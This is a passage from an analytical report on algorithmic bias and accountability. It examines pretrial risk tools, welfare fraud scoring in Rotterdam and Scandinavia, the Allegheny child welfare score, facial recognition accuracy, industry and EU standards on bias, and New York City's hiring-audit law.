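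The Pretrial Justice Institute, a non-profit, had encouraged courts to adopt pretrial risk scores. Its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) announced that they "can no longer be a part of our solution" because they are based on data that reflect structural racism. Some places that followed the institute's earlier advice had released many more defendants, but many had not, and racial disparities persisted in both. The institute already opposed using scores to decide who stays in jail, and it now also opposed using them to impose conditions such as electronic monitoring, curfews and drug tests.

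The objection to the data is strongest for minor offences, because arrests for them depend partly on where police patrol. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, describe research on software that sends more officers to places with recorded crime. The officers then find more crime there, which the software treats as confirmation. This happened even when the researchers started with random, invented records. Records of missed court dates depend much less on the police, because the court makes them, but they may not distinguish someone who fled from someone who had no transport.

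The Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) adds that the tools label people "risky" even when they will probably succeed on release. Suppose that police rearrest 20 per cent of the defendants with the highest score, whatever their race. Four out of five people labelled "high risk" are then not rearrested, but no comparison between groups would reveal this problem, because the score means the same for every group.

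Researchers disagree about how well the scores predict. In Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle's *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*, 27 researchers warned of serious flaws in the scores' accuracy and validity. Policy Research Associates, a research company, found that most of the tools predict missed court dates and new arrests accurately, and equally well across race and gender. NAPSA (2024), the association of pretrial agencies, likewise reports that most studies found no bias. These findings count against the claim that the tools predict badly, but not against the objection to the data, because the studies also rely on arrest records.

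The Appeal's *New Data Suggests Risk Assessment Tools Have Little Impact on Pretrial Incarceration* describes a database covering more than 1,000 counties, compiled by two campaign groups. It shows little evidence that courts' use of the scores reduced jailing or eliminated racial disparities. That is a poor result for supporters of the scores, which were meant to do both, but it does not help opponents show that the scores made things worse.

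Courts still use pretrial risk assessment tools. New Mexico has tested the Public Safety Assessment statewide, and California Courts' *Pretrial Release* lists studies of four tools and recommendations for mitigating bias. The Foundation endorsed these safeguards, but they do not address the Pretrial Justice Institute's objection to the data.

### Benefit checks in Rotterdam and elsewhere

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for fraud risk and investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores each year. The consultancy Accenture built the first version of the scoring system. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) describes inspectors searching one mother's laundry, counting toothbrushes and questioning her about her private life in front of her children. An official review later upheld her complaint.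 Such a visit would have been just as intrusive if the system had equal error rates across groups.

Getting the data took almost two years. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries for its series on such systems. Rotterdam was the only city to release both its code and its trained model. It refused to release the training data, but a file of charts it sent accidentally contained the underlying records, without names or postcodes.

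The records covered 12,707 past investigations, about half of which had found a breach of the rules. The data gave deliberate fraud and honest mistakes the same label. Only 52 of the people in the data were under 27, although a representative sample would have included about 880. Yet being young raised the risk score more than any other characteristic. The model also turned caseworkers' written comments into a yes or no, so "shows desire to achieve results" counted the same as "shows no desire to achieve results".

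The reporters ran the model on the real records and on altered copies. In one example, they changed a typical 30-year-old man's details one step at a time:

| Change | Places moved towards investigation | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 16,815 |
| Female instead of male | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Trouble paying bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

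Anyone ranked above 27,000 risked an investigation. In the real records, parents were slightly more than twice as likely as other people to fall in the top tenth, and people who had not met the Dutch language requirement were almost twice as likely as those who had.

These comparisons are of selection rates. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, the city withheld the data needed to compare errors, so the reporters could not tell whether parents or people with poor Dutch broke the rules more often. Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50 per cent better than random selection. If random checks would find 20 breaches per 100 people, the model would find 30. An AI ethicist who reviewed the evaluation called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh, but the gain is small for such an intrusive system.

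The city had found in its own tests that some groups were overrepresented among people with high scores. It removed some variables that could reveal ethnicity and suspended the model in 2021 when it could not eliminate the bias. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) dates the permanent end of the scoring to 2023. It argues that the scoring continued an older Dutch habit of treating single and migrant mothers as suspect, and that anyone who read the list of variables with this history in mind could have seen the problem before the city used the model.

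Comparing groups of welfare recipients also leaves out people who are never scored. Everyone on Rotterdam's list needed welfare, so even perfect parity between groups on the list would have subjected only poor people to this kind of scrutiny.

In France, the objection to the data is weaker, because CNAF built its current model on random checks. La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of older versions through information requests, tested them on invented families, and found that low income, unemployment and single parenthood raised the score. CNAF replies that large overpayments are much more common in some of the groups it checks more often. The campaigners' best argument is therefore about how inspections affect poor families. Their case before the Conseil d'État was still open in January 2026.

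Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) examined Denmark's benefits authority, Udbetaling Danmark. Amnesty interviewed claimants and obtained partly redacted documents about four fraud models, one of which uses people's ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. The authority refused to provide results by group, so Amnesty could not measure error rates. Amnesty objected to the surveillance and to the models' variables, and called for a ban on using "foreign affiliation" to score people. The authority rejected the criticism.

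The Swedish evidence is stronger. Journalists working with Amnesty obtained data on 6,129 parents whom Sweden's social insurance agency had investigated in 2017 over claims for temporary child benefit. About 1,000 of them had been chosen at random, so the journalists could estimate how often the agency's model was wrong. It wrongly flagged women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree more often than others. The agency defended its checks as lawful, but stopped using the model in 2025 after the data protection authority began to investigate.

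Statistical tests helped to end the systems in Rotterdam and Sweden, so testing does not only legitimise such systems. When an authority releases no results by group, as in Denmark, its critics have to argue from principle.

### A child welfare score and its reviews

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. When someone reports suspected child neglect, the tool gives the family a score from 1 to 20, and staff then decide whether to investigate. A score of 18 or more normally leads to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it. State law requires the county to investigate the most serious allegations whatever the score.

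The tool estimates the chance that a judge will remove a child from home within two years. The county treats removal, an official decision, as a sign of serious harm. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but the department that runs the tool dropped this because a new report might not mean serious abuse or neglect (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). Critics could argue that removal might not mean serious abuse or neglect either, although a judge examines the evidence before ordering it.

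*The Devil is in the Details* (2023), by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, examined the tool using data requested from the county. Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues calculated scores for families reported between 2010 and 2014, before the tool existed. It would have labelled about 33 per cent of Black households "high risk", compared with 20 per cent of other households.

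Part of the difference came from how the county displays the scores. The tool scores each child separately, but staff see only the household's highest score. If each child had an independent 10 per cent chance of a high score, a one-child family would have a 10 per cent chance of the label and a four-child family a 34 per cent chance. The researchers also criticised the use of jail records, which a parent can never escape, and public mental health records, which leave out people who pay for private care.

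The paper found that other designs could have reduced the racial gap without a meaningful loss of accuracy. On its own, this finding supports using a less discriminatory alternative. But the paper also questions whether anyone should use such tools at all, since families have no real way to challenge a score.

Gerchick and colleagues say the county never responded to their draft. In a 2024 paper, the county defends the tool with studies showing that racial gaps narrowed. It also discusses *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), a study in which researchers asked 35 people, including parents, social workers and lawyers, about predictive tools. The participants worried about surveillance and racism, wanted affected families to have more say, and thought the money would be better spent on families. The county wrote that the concerns "did not appear justified".

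This is the best example here of a metric giving a system legitimacy. Evidence of smaller racial gaps addresses the concern about racism, but not the concern about how to spend the money. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) finds a similar pattern in the county's consultations. The county held six meetings about the project, but the outside "stakeholders" named in its evaluation were mostly professionals, including caseworkers, service providers and a judge.

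A related objection is that ranking people for scarce help can itself create large gaps between groups. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, prove this for systems that serve the neediest category first. Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each, and 90 people in A and 10 in B have urgent needs, while the rest have lesser needs. With 150 places, everyone with urgent needs and half of the others get help, which is 95 per cent of A and 55 per cent of B. With 100 places, the figures are 90 and 10 per cent, although the system treats everyone in the same category alike. Helping the neediest first may still be right, but reducing this disparity would take more places rather than a better model.

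### Would people decide more fairly without the score?

The main reply to calls for abolition is that officials are biased too. Some of the best evidence for this reply comes from Allegheny County. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) compared decisions about Black and white children before and after the county introduced the tool. The racial gap in investigation rates fell by 19 per cent overall and by 46 per cent among families with the same score.

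They also looked at what happened after an investigation began. Other changes in the county could have affected these results, so their comparison group was the cases that the law required staff to investigate. The racial gap in removals from home fell by about 3 percentage points, or 70 per cent. The investigators who visited families never saw the scores, so the tool must have worked by changing which families they visited.

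Two of the three researchers disclose that they had helped to build the tool. A separate evaluation that the county commissioned also found reductions. A randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, found that it halved the racial gap in investigations and reduced the number of children in hospital with injuries. This trial is especially important because it measured harm to children, which predicting a court order does not.

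A smaller gap does not necessarily mean fewer investigations of Black families, because an office could narrow it by investigating more white families. After Allegheny's staff got the tool, they investigated more of the highest-risk cases and fewer of the lowest-risk ones. Rittenhouse and colleagues do not claim to know whether families were better off overall. Anyone who considers an investigation harmful in itself would need to count the total number of investigations and weigh it against the abuse that investigators discover.

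*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports that Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues found that the tool's predictions were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. Their study compared workers who had the score with a hypothetical system that followed it automatically, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared workers who had the score with workers who did not. The two studies' findings can both be true if people with a score decide more fairly than either people or scores alone.

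The effect of a risk score depends on how people use it. When a fault made Allegheny County's child welfare tool display some wrong scores, workers' decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored middling scores and were unlikely to change a decision to match a score. If that is typical, scores may have less effect, good or bad, than their supporters and opponents expect.

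Results from criminal courts are less favourable. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a study of Kentucky, where judges responded differently to the same risk score depending on the defendant's race, which increased racial disparity in bail decisions. A study of sentencing in Virginia found that risk scores had no effect on racial disparities. So removing a score could make decisions fairer in one place and less fair in another.

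Allegheny still describes the tool as part of its screening process. Families with disabled members filed civil rights complaints about it in 2022. Their lawyer told the ABA Journal that the US Justice Department had opened an investigation, but the department declined to comment (*Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*).

### Facial recognition as the errors shrink

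Facial recognition is a harder case for people who reject a system whatever the metric, because early campaigns against it relied heavily on metrics. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed people's sex from photographs. The programs were wrong about up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

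Programs that identify people, rather than guess their sex, also showed large gaps when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 of them in 2019. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many made 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Some of the most accurate programs for searching a database showed no detectable gap in false matches, so the problem was not inherent in the technology.

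In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the live facial recognition system that London's Metropolitan Police uses to compare passers-by with a watchlist. The laboratory found no statistically significant differences by race or sex at the stricter settings, but more false matches for Black people at looser ones.

The laboratory also tested the software that British police used to search a national database of photographs. The results, published in December 2025, show that when the person was not in the database, the software at a loose setting returned a false match in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. Police chiefs had ordered a stricter setting, but reversed the decision after the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement that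 showed no significant bias in tests.

In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces with its live cameras and made 962 arrests as a result. The system produced ten false alerts, about one per 300,000 faces or one per 200 alerts. Eight of the ten were for Black people, but ten errors are too few to show reliably whether the system is biased.

If the remaining gaps disappeared, the objection to biased records would be much weaker, because whether a camera has matched the right person is a matter of fact. Police would still decide, though, who goes on the watchlist and where to put the cameras. The objection to scrutiny would also remain. Police scanned millions of people they had no reason to suspect, and a more accurate system would be better at tracking people who attend a protest or visit a clinic.

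Supporters can reply that most passers-by lose nothing if police delete their images at once, and that officers who rely on their own judgement are not neutral. Police in England and Wales search Black people several times as often as white people, relative to population. To justify a complete ban, opponents must therefore argue that mass scanning is a serious harm even without errors, or that governments will not keep to narrow uses. The European Union's AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, however accurate the software is, except for listed purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack.

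## Industry bodies and standards committees

Industry bodies generally treat bias as a risk that companies should manage. A company lists the ways its system could harm people, estimates how likely and how serious each harm is, reduces the harms it considers too great, and keeps checking once the system is in use. This approach does not forbid any particular disparity, and a company may leave a risk in place if it decides it is acceptable.

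*Confronting Bias* is a framework published in June 2021 by BSA, also known as the Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies. It argues that companies should build checks into every stage of their work because fixed rules quickly become outdated, as they do in cybersecurity. BSA also called for legislation on the day it published the framework.

A "risk" can be a danger to the public or to the company. Management standards usually define it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so a fine or bad publicity could count. The EU's AI Act defines it by the likelihood and severity of harm. The European Commission cited this difference when it ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard for AI, was unsuitable for meeting one of the Act's requirements. BSA's framework is mostly about harm to the public, but the company still judges how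 much harm is acceptable.

### When is a disparity unjustified?

BSA calls an AI system biased if it "systematically and unjustifiably" produces worse outcomes for particular demographic groups. The imaginary benefits office, which flags 40 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, is therefore biased only if it cannot justify the difference. The proposed AI Civil Rights Act defines disparate impact in almost the same way, but it lets a court reject a company's justification. Under BSA's framework, the company's own managers assess it.

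According to BSA, using an input closely linked to a protected characteristic is justified only if the input has a "strong logical relationship" to the outcome, a stricter condition than showing that a model predicts well. Income differs between women and men, but a lender may use it because it affects people's ability to repay. Shoe size also differs, and a lender has no such reason to use it. A harder example is whether an applicant owns a Mac or a PC, which may help to predict repayment but is also correlated with race. BSA warns against using it.

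*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness into Facebook job advertisements that did not target either sex. In France, women made up 93 per cent of the people who saw advertisements for preschool teachers and 6 per cent of those who saw advertisements for mechanics. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France ruled that the disparity was discriminatory. Meta rejected the French ruling in 2025, arguing that its algorithms select the people most interested, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine.

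Meta and its critics could both accept BSA's definition of bias and still disagree about Facebook. Meta would say that women's and men's different interests justify the gap. Its critics could answer that past exclusion shaped those interests, and that a woman who never sees a mechanic's job advertised cannot apply for it.

### From 21 definitions to the developer's choice

BSA leaves the choice of fairness metric to the developer. Its argument runs as follows:

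1. There are at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, a figure it takes from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, and no system can satisfy them all.
2. No single definition has universal support.
3. Developers must therefore decide which metric best suits the system they are building.

The premises are sound, but they show only that someone has to choose a fairness metric. A legislature could choose one for lending, a regulator could do so for tenant screening, or a city could ask its welfare claimants which metric to use. American agencies made such a choice for hiring in 1978, when they adopted the four-fifths rule.

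BSA's conclusion depends on two further premises, one of which is that developers know best which metric suits their system. Developers understand the data and the technology, but they need more than technical knowledge to judge how bad each kind of error is. A single metric for every use of AI would still be a mistake, since wrongly investigating someone for fraud and missing a cancer require different priorities.

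The other premise is that developers will choose metrics impartially. But a company has an interest in picking a metric it can easily pass, and even the benefits office passed three of the seven comparisons in its table. BSA's framework makes this harder. The company chooses its metrics during design, before seeing any test results, and records why it rejected the others. The metrics have to be consistent with the law, and staff who did not build the system review the tests. However, the company does not have to publish any of this, so a rejected applicant might never learn which metric it used.

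The redlining bank would pass if it chose predictive parity as its metric. But BSA also tells developers to look for inputs that act as proxies for race, so the bank would have to explain why it used postcodes and ignored income. An honest reviewer would probably stop the project at that point, but a manager who wanted to keep the model could truthfully write that postcodes predict default.

BSA also claims that bias is impossible to eliminate because nobody agrees on how to measure it, but this does not follow. A developer can often eliminate a disparity under one definition, and Defrance and De Bie found that some definitions can be satisfied at the same time. Disagreement about the right measure makes it harder to prove that a system is fair, but it does not excuse a disparity that the company could easily remove.

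### What each company has to do

BSA's impact assessment, a documented review of a system's purpose, risks and safeguards, has three phases:

| Phase | What the company records | What can change the project |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The system's purpose, the fairness metrics, the people it may affect, and the origin and gaps of the data | Senior managers decide whether to go ahead with a high-risk system |
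| Development | Reasons for using inputs linked to protected characteristics, reasons for the choice of model, and test results by group | Developers revise the model if it fails the chosen metric |
| Deployment | Who answers for errors, how staff monitor the system, and when they will audit or retire it | A fall in performance, or new data unlike the training data, leads to a review |

The revisions in the second phase are the usual changes to the data, the training or the predictions. BSA does not expressly require a company to keep looking for a less discriminatory model once the first one has passed. It does recommend a way for people affected by important decisions to appeal them.

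BSA divides these duties between the developer, which makes a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A developer that sells the same fixed model to everyone bears most of the responsibility for the model's risks. If customers can retrain the model on their own data, they share that responsibility with the developer. If the developer builds a model to order from a customer's data, the customer bears most of the responsibility. A city that commissioned a welfare model from a consultancy would therefore have most of the duties, even if only the consultancy understood the code. BSA expects the developer to supply enough documentation for the city to make its own assessment.

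The deployer needs to test the system because the same model can perform differently in a new place. Suppose a developer tests a fraud score in one city and gets the same results as the benefits office, with 75 per cent of flags correct in both groups. It then sells the score to a second city, where 20 per cent of claims in each group contain errors. If the score's error rates for each group stay the same, 75 per cent of flags will still be correct in group B, but only 53 per cent in group A.

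### International standards without a threshold

Standards committees bring together experts from companies, governments and other organisations to agree on common technical methods. The best-known international ones belong to ISO and the IEC, which publish their AI documents jointly.

ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (TR 24027, 2021) has separate entries for equalized odds, equality of opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality. All but demographic parity compare error rates. Predictive parity and calibration have no separate entries, so an auditor who used only the named metrics would test COMPAS for unequal error rates, as ProPublica did, but would miss the predictive parity that Northpointe cited in its defence. The document is a technical report, so it provides information but cannot impose requirements.

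A later document, ISO/IEC TS 12791, describes ways to treat unwanted bias in models that sort cases into categories or predict amounts. In *Standardised bias?*, Davis and Schmidt (2025) observe that the document avoids the questions of what bias is and how developers ought to correct it. They consider reaching agreement on those questions politically sensitive for an international body. A committee can more easily agree on how to reweight data than on whether a given gap between groups is unjust.

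The engineering association IEEE published a standard on algorithmic bias, IEEE 7003-2024. It covers the process an organisation follows, which includes keeping a "bias profile" to record its decisions about bias throughout a system's life.

In the United States, NIST's Special Publication 1270 (2022) distinguishes three sources of bias. Systemic bias comes from the rules and habits of institutions, such as schools that gave Black pupils a worse education. Statistical bias comes from faulty data or methods, such as Rotterdam's training records, which included only 52 people under 27. Human bias comes from people's judgement, as when a caseworker trusts a score too readily. NIST warns against concentrating on statistical bias. Correcting a sample will not improve the schools or the caseworker's judgement.

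None of these four documents sets a numerical limit on disparities. Leaving one out is reasonable, because a limit designed for one setting can fail in another. The four-fifths rule, for example, was designed for hiring and can miss a large disparity in fraud investigations. But a company can follow all four documents and still have a very large gap between groups.

### How EU law leads to a standard on bias

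Article 10 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, called providers in the Act, to examine their data for possible biases and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, lending, education and welfare. The Act doesn't specify a fairness metric or a limit on disparities.

Standards are meant to supply the detail for the EU's AI Act. The European Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, and their joint committee, JTC 21, does the drafting. If the Commission approves a finished standard, it publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with the corresponding part of the Act. A company may use another method but must show that it is good enough. The presumption covers only the AI Act, so a company that followed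 the standard could still lose a discrimination case.

The committee missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Partly because of this delay, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules themselves. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and welfare now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

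The Omnibus also changed the rule on using sensitive data to look for bias. To compare error rates by ethnicity, a provider must know or estimate people's ethnicity, but EU data protection law generally forbids companies to process such data. The ban also covers health and religion, but not sex or age. Article 10 originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems when the processing was strictly necessary. According to a Council of the EU document, the Commission proposed extending the exception to providers and deployers of all AI systems. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities wanted to keep the requirement that the processing be strictly necessary.

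The final law added Article 4a on detecting bias. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces it in the Act's opening chapter, outside the rules for high-risk systems, which is consistent with the wider scope the Commission wanted.

### The draft European standard

JTC 21 opened the draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, for public comment in October 2026, and it was still a draft in December. The Act's standard on quality management was the first to reach the Official Journal, about eight and a half months after its comment period closed. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the quality management draft had attracted 1,288 comments and at first failed to win enough votes from national standards bodies. If comments on the bias standard close early in 2027 and the remaining steps take as long, it will reach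 the Official Journal in autumn 2027, shortly before the high-risk rules apply.

According to Napolitano, the draft requires providers to identify the groups at risk, starting with the characteristics listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin and disability. Providers must choose and justify a metric for each risk, and decide before testing how large an error they will tolerate. They must record all this in a bias profile, which becomes part of the system's technical documentation. The draft requires tests of the data and the system's output, but only recommends tests of its real-world effects.

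The draft also requires a provider to show that a system is acceptable, rather than presuming it is until someone proves otherwise. This matters when evidence is scarce. Suppose a provider will tolerate a gap of five percentage points in false positive rates. It tests 200 correct claims from each group and wrongly flags 20 in group A and 16 in group B, a gap of two points. With so few claims, the true gap could plausibly be more than seven points, so an auditor who required proof would ask for more data. An auditor who presumed fairness would pass the system, because an ordinary significance test would find no clear difference.

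With 2,000 claims from each group and the same rates, the two-point gap is statistically significant, so the first auditor would now object to the system. The second would now pass it, because the true gap is very unlikely to exceed four points. Providers therefore benefit from testing thoroughly under the draft's approach and from testing as little as possible under the ordinary one.

The draft's weakness is that it requires a tolerance but lets providers choose the figure. A provider that allowed a gap of 20 points could easily pass if it recorded that figure in advance and the authorities accepted its reasons. BSA's framework similarly requires a metric but doesn't specify which one.

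### Bias that the provider does not want

The draft's scope has attracted less attention than its tests but may matter as much. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN, says the standard covers, among other things, bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", judged by what they specified for the system. ETUC's newsletter paraphrases this as bias that providers and deployers do not intend.

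One legitimate reason for the word "unwanted" is that statisticians can call any systematic difference a bias, including differences that a useful model needs. A fraud model should flag claims with errors more often than correct ones, and a medical model may need to distinguish women from men. The standard has to separate these differences from the ones that providers should correct.

Read literally, though, the phrase means judging bias against a company's own specification. If Meta specified that its system should show job advertisements to the people most likely to click on them, an audience of mechanics that was 94 per cent male might meet that specification. Disparate impact law developed because harmful rules, such as the power company's diploma requirement, are often deliberate choices made for another purpose.

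The rest of the draft makes this reading less likely. The scope "includes" unwanted bias, so it may cover other kinds, and it refers to the AI Act, which aims to protect fundamental rights. Providers also have to start from the Charter's list of characteristics, regardless of their specification. The draft would be clearer if the test were whether a disparity was justified to the people it affects, rather than whether the company wanted it.

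### Who sits on the committee

Critics object that private committees are settling a question of rights. Davis and Schmidt accept that standards can adapt to new technology faster than legislation and give companies more certainty. But they describe a dilemma for CEN and CENELEC, which arguably lack the legitimacy to decide for themselves what counts as bias, but may never find consensus among groups with opposing interests. The organisations could also produce a standard too vague to guide anyone, or too rigid for the many different uses of AI.

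In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the committee's work. It wanted the committee to publish its minutes and name its experts' employers, and it wanted consultants to disclose their clients.

The Commission replied in February 2026 that writing technical rules requires industry expertise and that companies are their main users. It also cited a survey in which more than half of the committee's experts were independent or came from civil society groups, public authorities and academia. Organisations representing consumers, trade unions and small businesses have seats and receive EU funding, and Equinet, the network of national equality bodies, also takes part.

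The survey is weak evidence either way. ETUC reports that 146 of 195 eligible people answered it. If just over half of them came from outside industry and everyone who did not answer worked for a company, people from outside industry would make up only 38 per cent of those eligible. "Independent" experts may also include consultants with corporate clients. People outside the committee cannot check, because its code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another's affiliations, and even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert. A headcount also does not measure influence, and the Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process make it hard for civil society groups to contribute.

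The two sides also disagree about when the public should see the work. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to finished standards that form part of EU law. The European Commission argues that the ruling does not apply to drafts and minutes, which have no legal effect. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that important issues remained, given the standards' potential impact on fundamental rights. On 25 November 2026 she found no maladministration by the Commission. Two days later, her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had nevertheless asked for more openness.

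Public authorities keep some control. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, the Commission can refuse to approve the standard, and the European Parliament or a national government can object to it afterwards. But the Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. Article 10 requires only "appropriate" steps against bias, so a standard that left the metric and the tolerance to providers might well pass that review. The Commission would then have treated the choice of metric and tolerance as technical, even though it determines which mistakes a benefits office or an employer may make, and about whom.

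## What counts as accountability

If a company or agency may choose its own fairness metric, much depends on who can question that choice. In a widely used definition, the political scientist Mark Bovens calls people accountable when they must explain their conduct to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The arrangements that campaigners, companies and governments propose for algorithms meet this definition to different degrees:

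| | Who acts | What they disclose | Who can check it | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written impact assessment | The system's maker or user | Often only a summary, or nothing | Managers, sometimes a regulator | The organisation decides what to do |
| Independent bias audit | An outside auditor, usually paid by the company | Results by group, if the law requires publication | The auditor, and readers of the published figures | Nothing, unless a law sets a consequence |
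| Public register | The agency that uses the system | The system's purpose and a description of it | Anyone can read an entry, but few can verify it | Pressure from the press or politicians |
| Notice, explanation and appeal | The person affected | That a system was used, and the main reasons for the decision | That person and a human reviewer | The agency may change one decision |
| Right to sue | The person affected, or a group | Whatever evidence the court orders | A judge | Compensation, or an order to change or stop |

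Appeals, audits and lawsuits catch different faults. In the imaginary benefits office, a claimant with a right of appeal could get a mistaken flag corrected, but would not discover that the office wrongly flags correct claims more often in group A than in group B. An audit could reveal that gap, but would not by itself cancel anyone's investigation. A lawsuit might correct the flag and reveal the gap, but only if the claimant found out that a system had scored her.

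The words "audit" and "assessment" also carry different expectations. Goodman, in *Algorithmic Bias and Accountability*, describes an audit as an independent evaluation that serves outsiders and determines whether a system meets a standard. An assessment is usually internal and gives the organisation advice. New York City's hiring law falls between the two because it requires an independent test but sets no standard to meet.

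### New York City's impact ratio

Local Law 144, which the city enacted in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses a covered tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test it every year and must post a summary online. New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation:

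impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

The auditor calculates the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. These are four of the 14 combinations in the city's own example, a tool that screens CVs:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2% | 0.981 |
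| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The last ratio is the only one in the example below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. It is based on only 17 women, and selecting one more of them would raise it to about 0.90. The audit rule also lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, and these women make up 0.7 per cent. The auditor would still have to publish their number and selection rate and justify the omission.

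Many tools score people instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can hide disparities in whom an employer selects using the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.11.

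Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet. In another of the city's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could post that result and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

The audit does not cover age or disability, so it would not have tested two of Derek Mobley's three complaints about Workday's software. It also does not compare error rates, which would require knowing how rejected candidates would have performed. It therefore tests for approximate demographic parity and shares that criterion's weaknesses.

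### Who decides whether the law applies

The city's rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If an employer ranks finalists for promotion by a software score worth 40 per cent, an interview worth 35 and references worth 25, the rule applies. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the rule no longer applies, although the software is the same and may be just as biased.

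Employers make this judgement themselves. Candidates cannot see the weights and have no formal way to challenge the employer's conclusion.

The rule took this form after two rounds of public comment from employers, law firms, software developers and advocacy groups. The New York Times reported in May 2023 that BSA, the software trade association, had called independent audits unfeasible because auditing still lacked agreed standards. The city kept the requirement for an independent auditor and barred anyone with a financial interest in the employer or vendor from the role. It also allowed employers that use the same tool to combine their data for one audit. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) summarises research by Groves and colleagues, which found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of a covered tool and the omission of disability, pregnancy and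 age.

Advocacy groups wanted a stronger law. Goodman quotes the New York Civil Liberties Union, which called it "too weak to make much of a difference". Goodman also compares the law with ten demands from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group. These would require companies to pause a biased system until they had fixed it, and to abandon it if they could not. The law does well on notice, individual rights and enforcement, but does not prohibit algorithmic discrimination.

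Even those good marks look generous. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires at least ten business days' notice and lets candidates ask for an alternative process, but under the city's rule employers need not provide one. Candidates can find out which characteristics the tool assesses and what data it collects, but they have no right under this law to learn why the tool rejected them or to appeal. Goodman's scorecard also treats a right to sue as part of good enforcement, but the law gives job seekers no new one.

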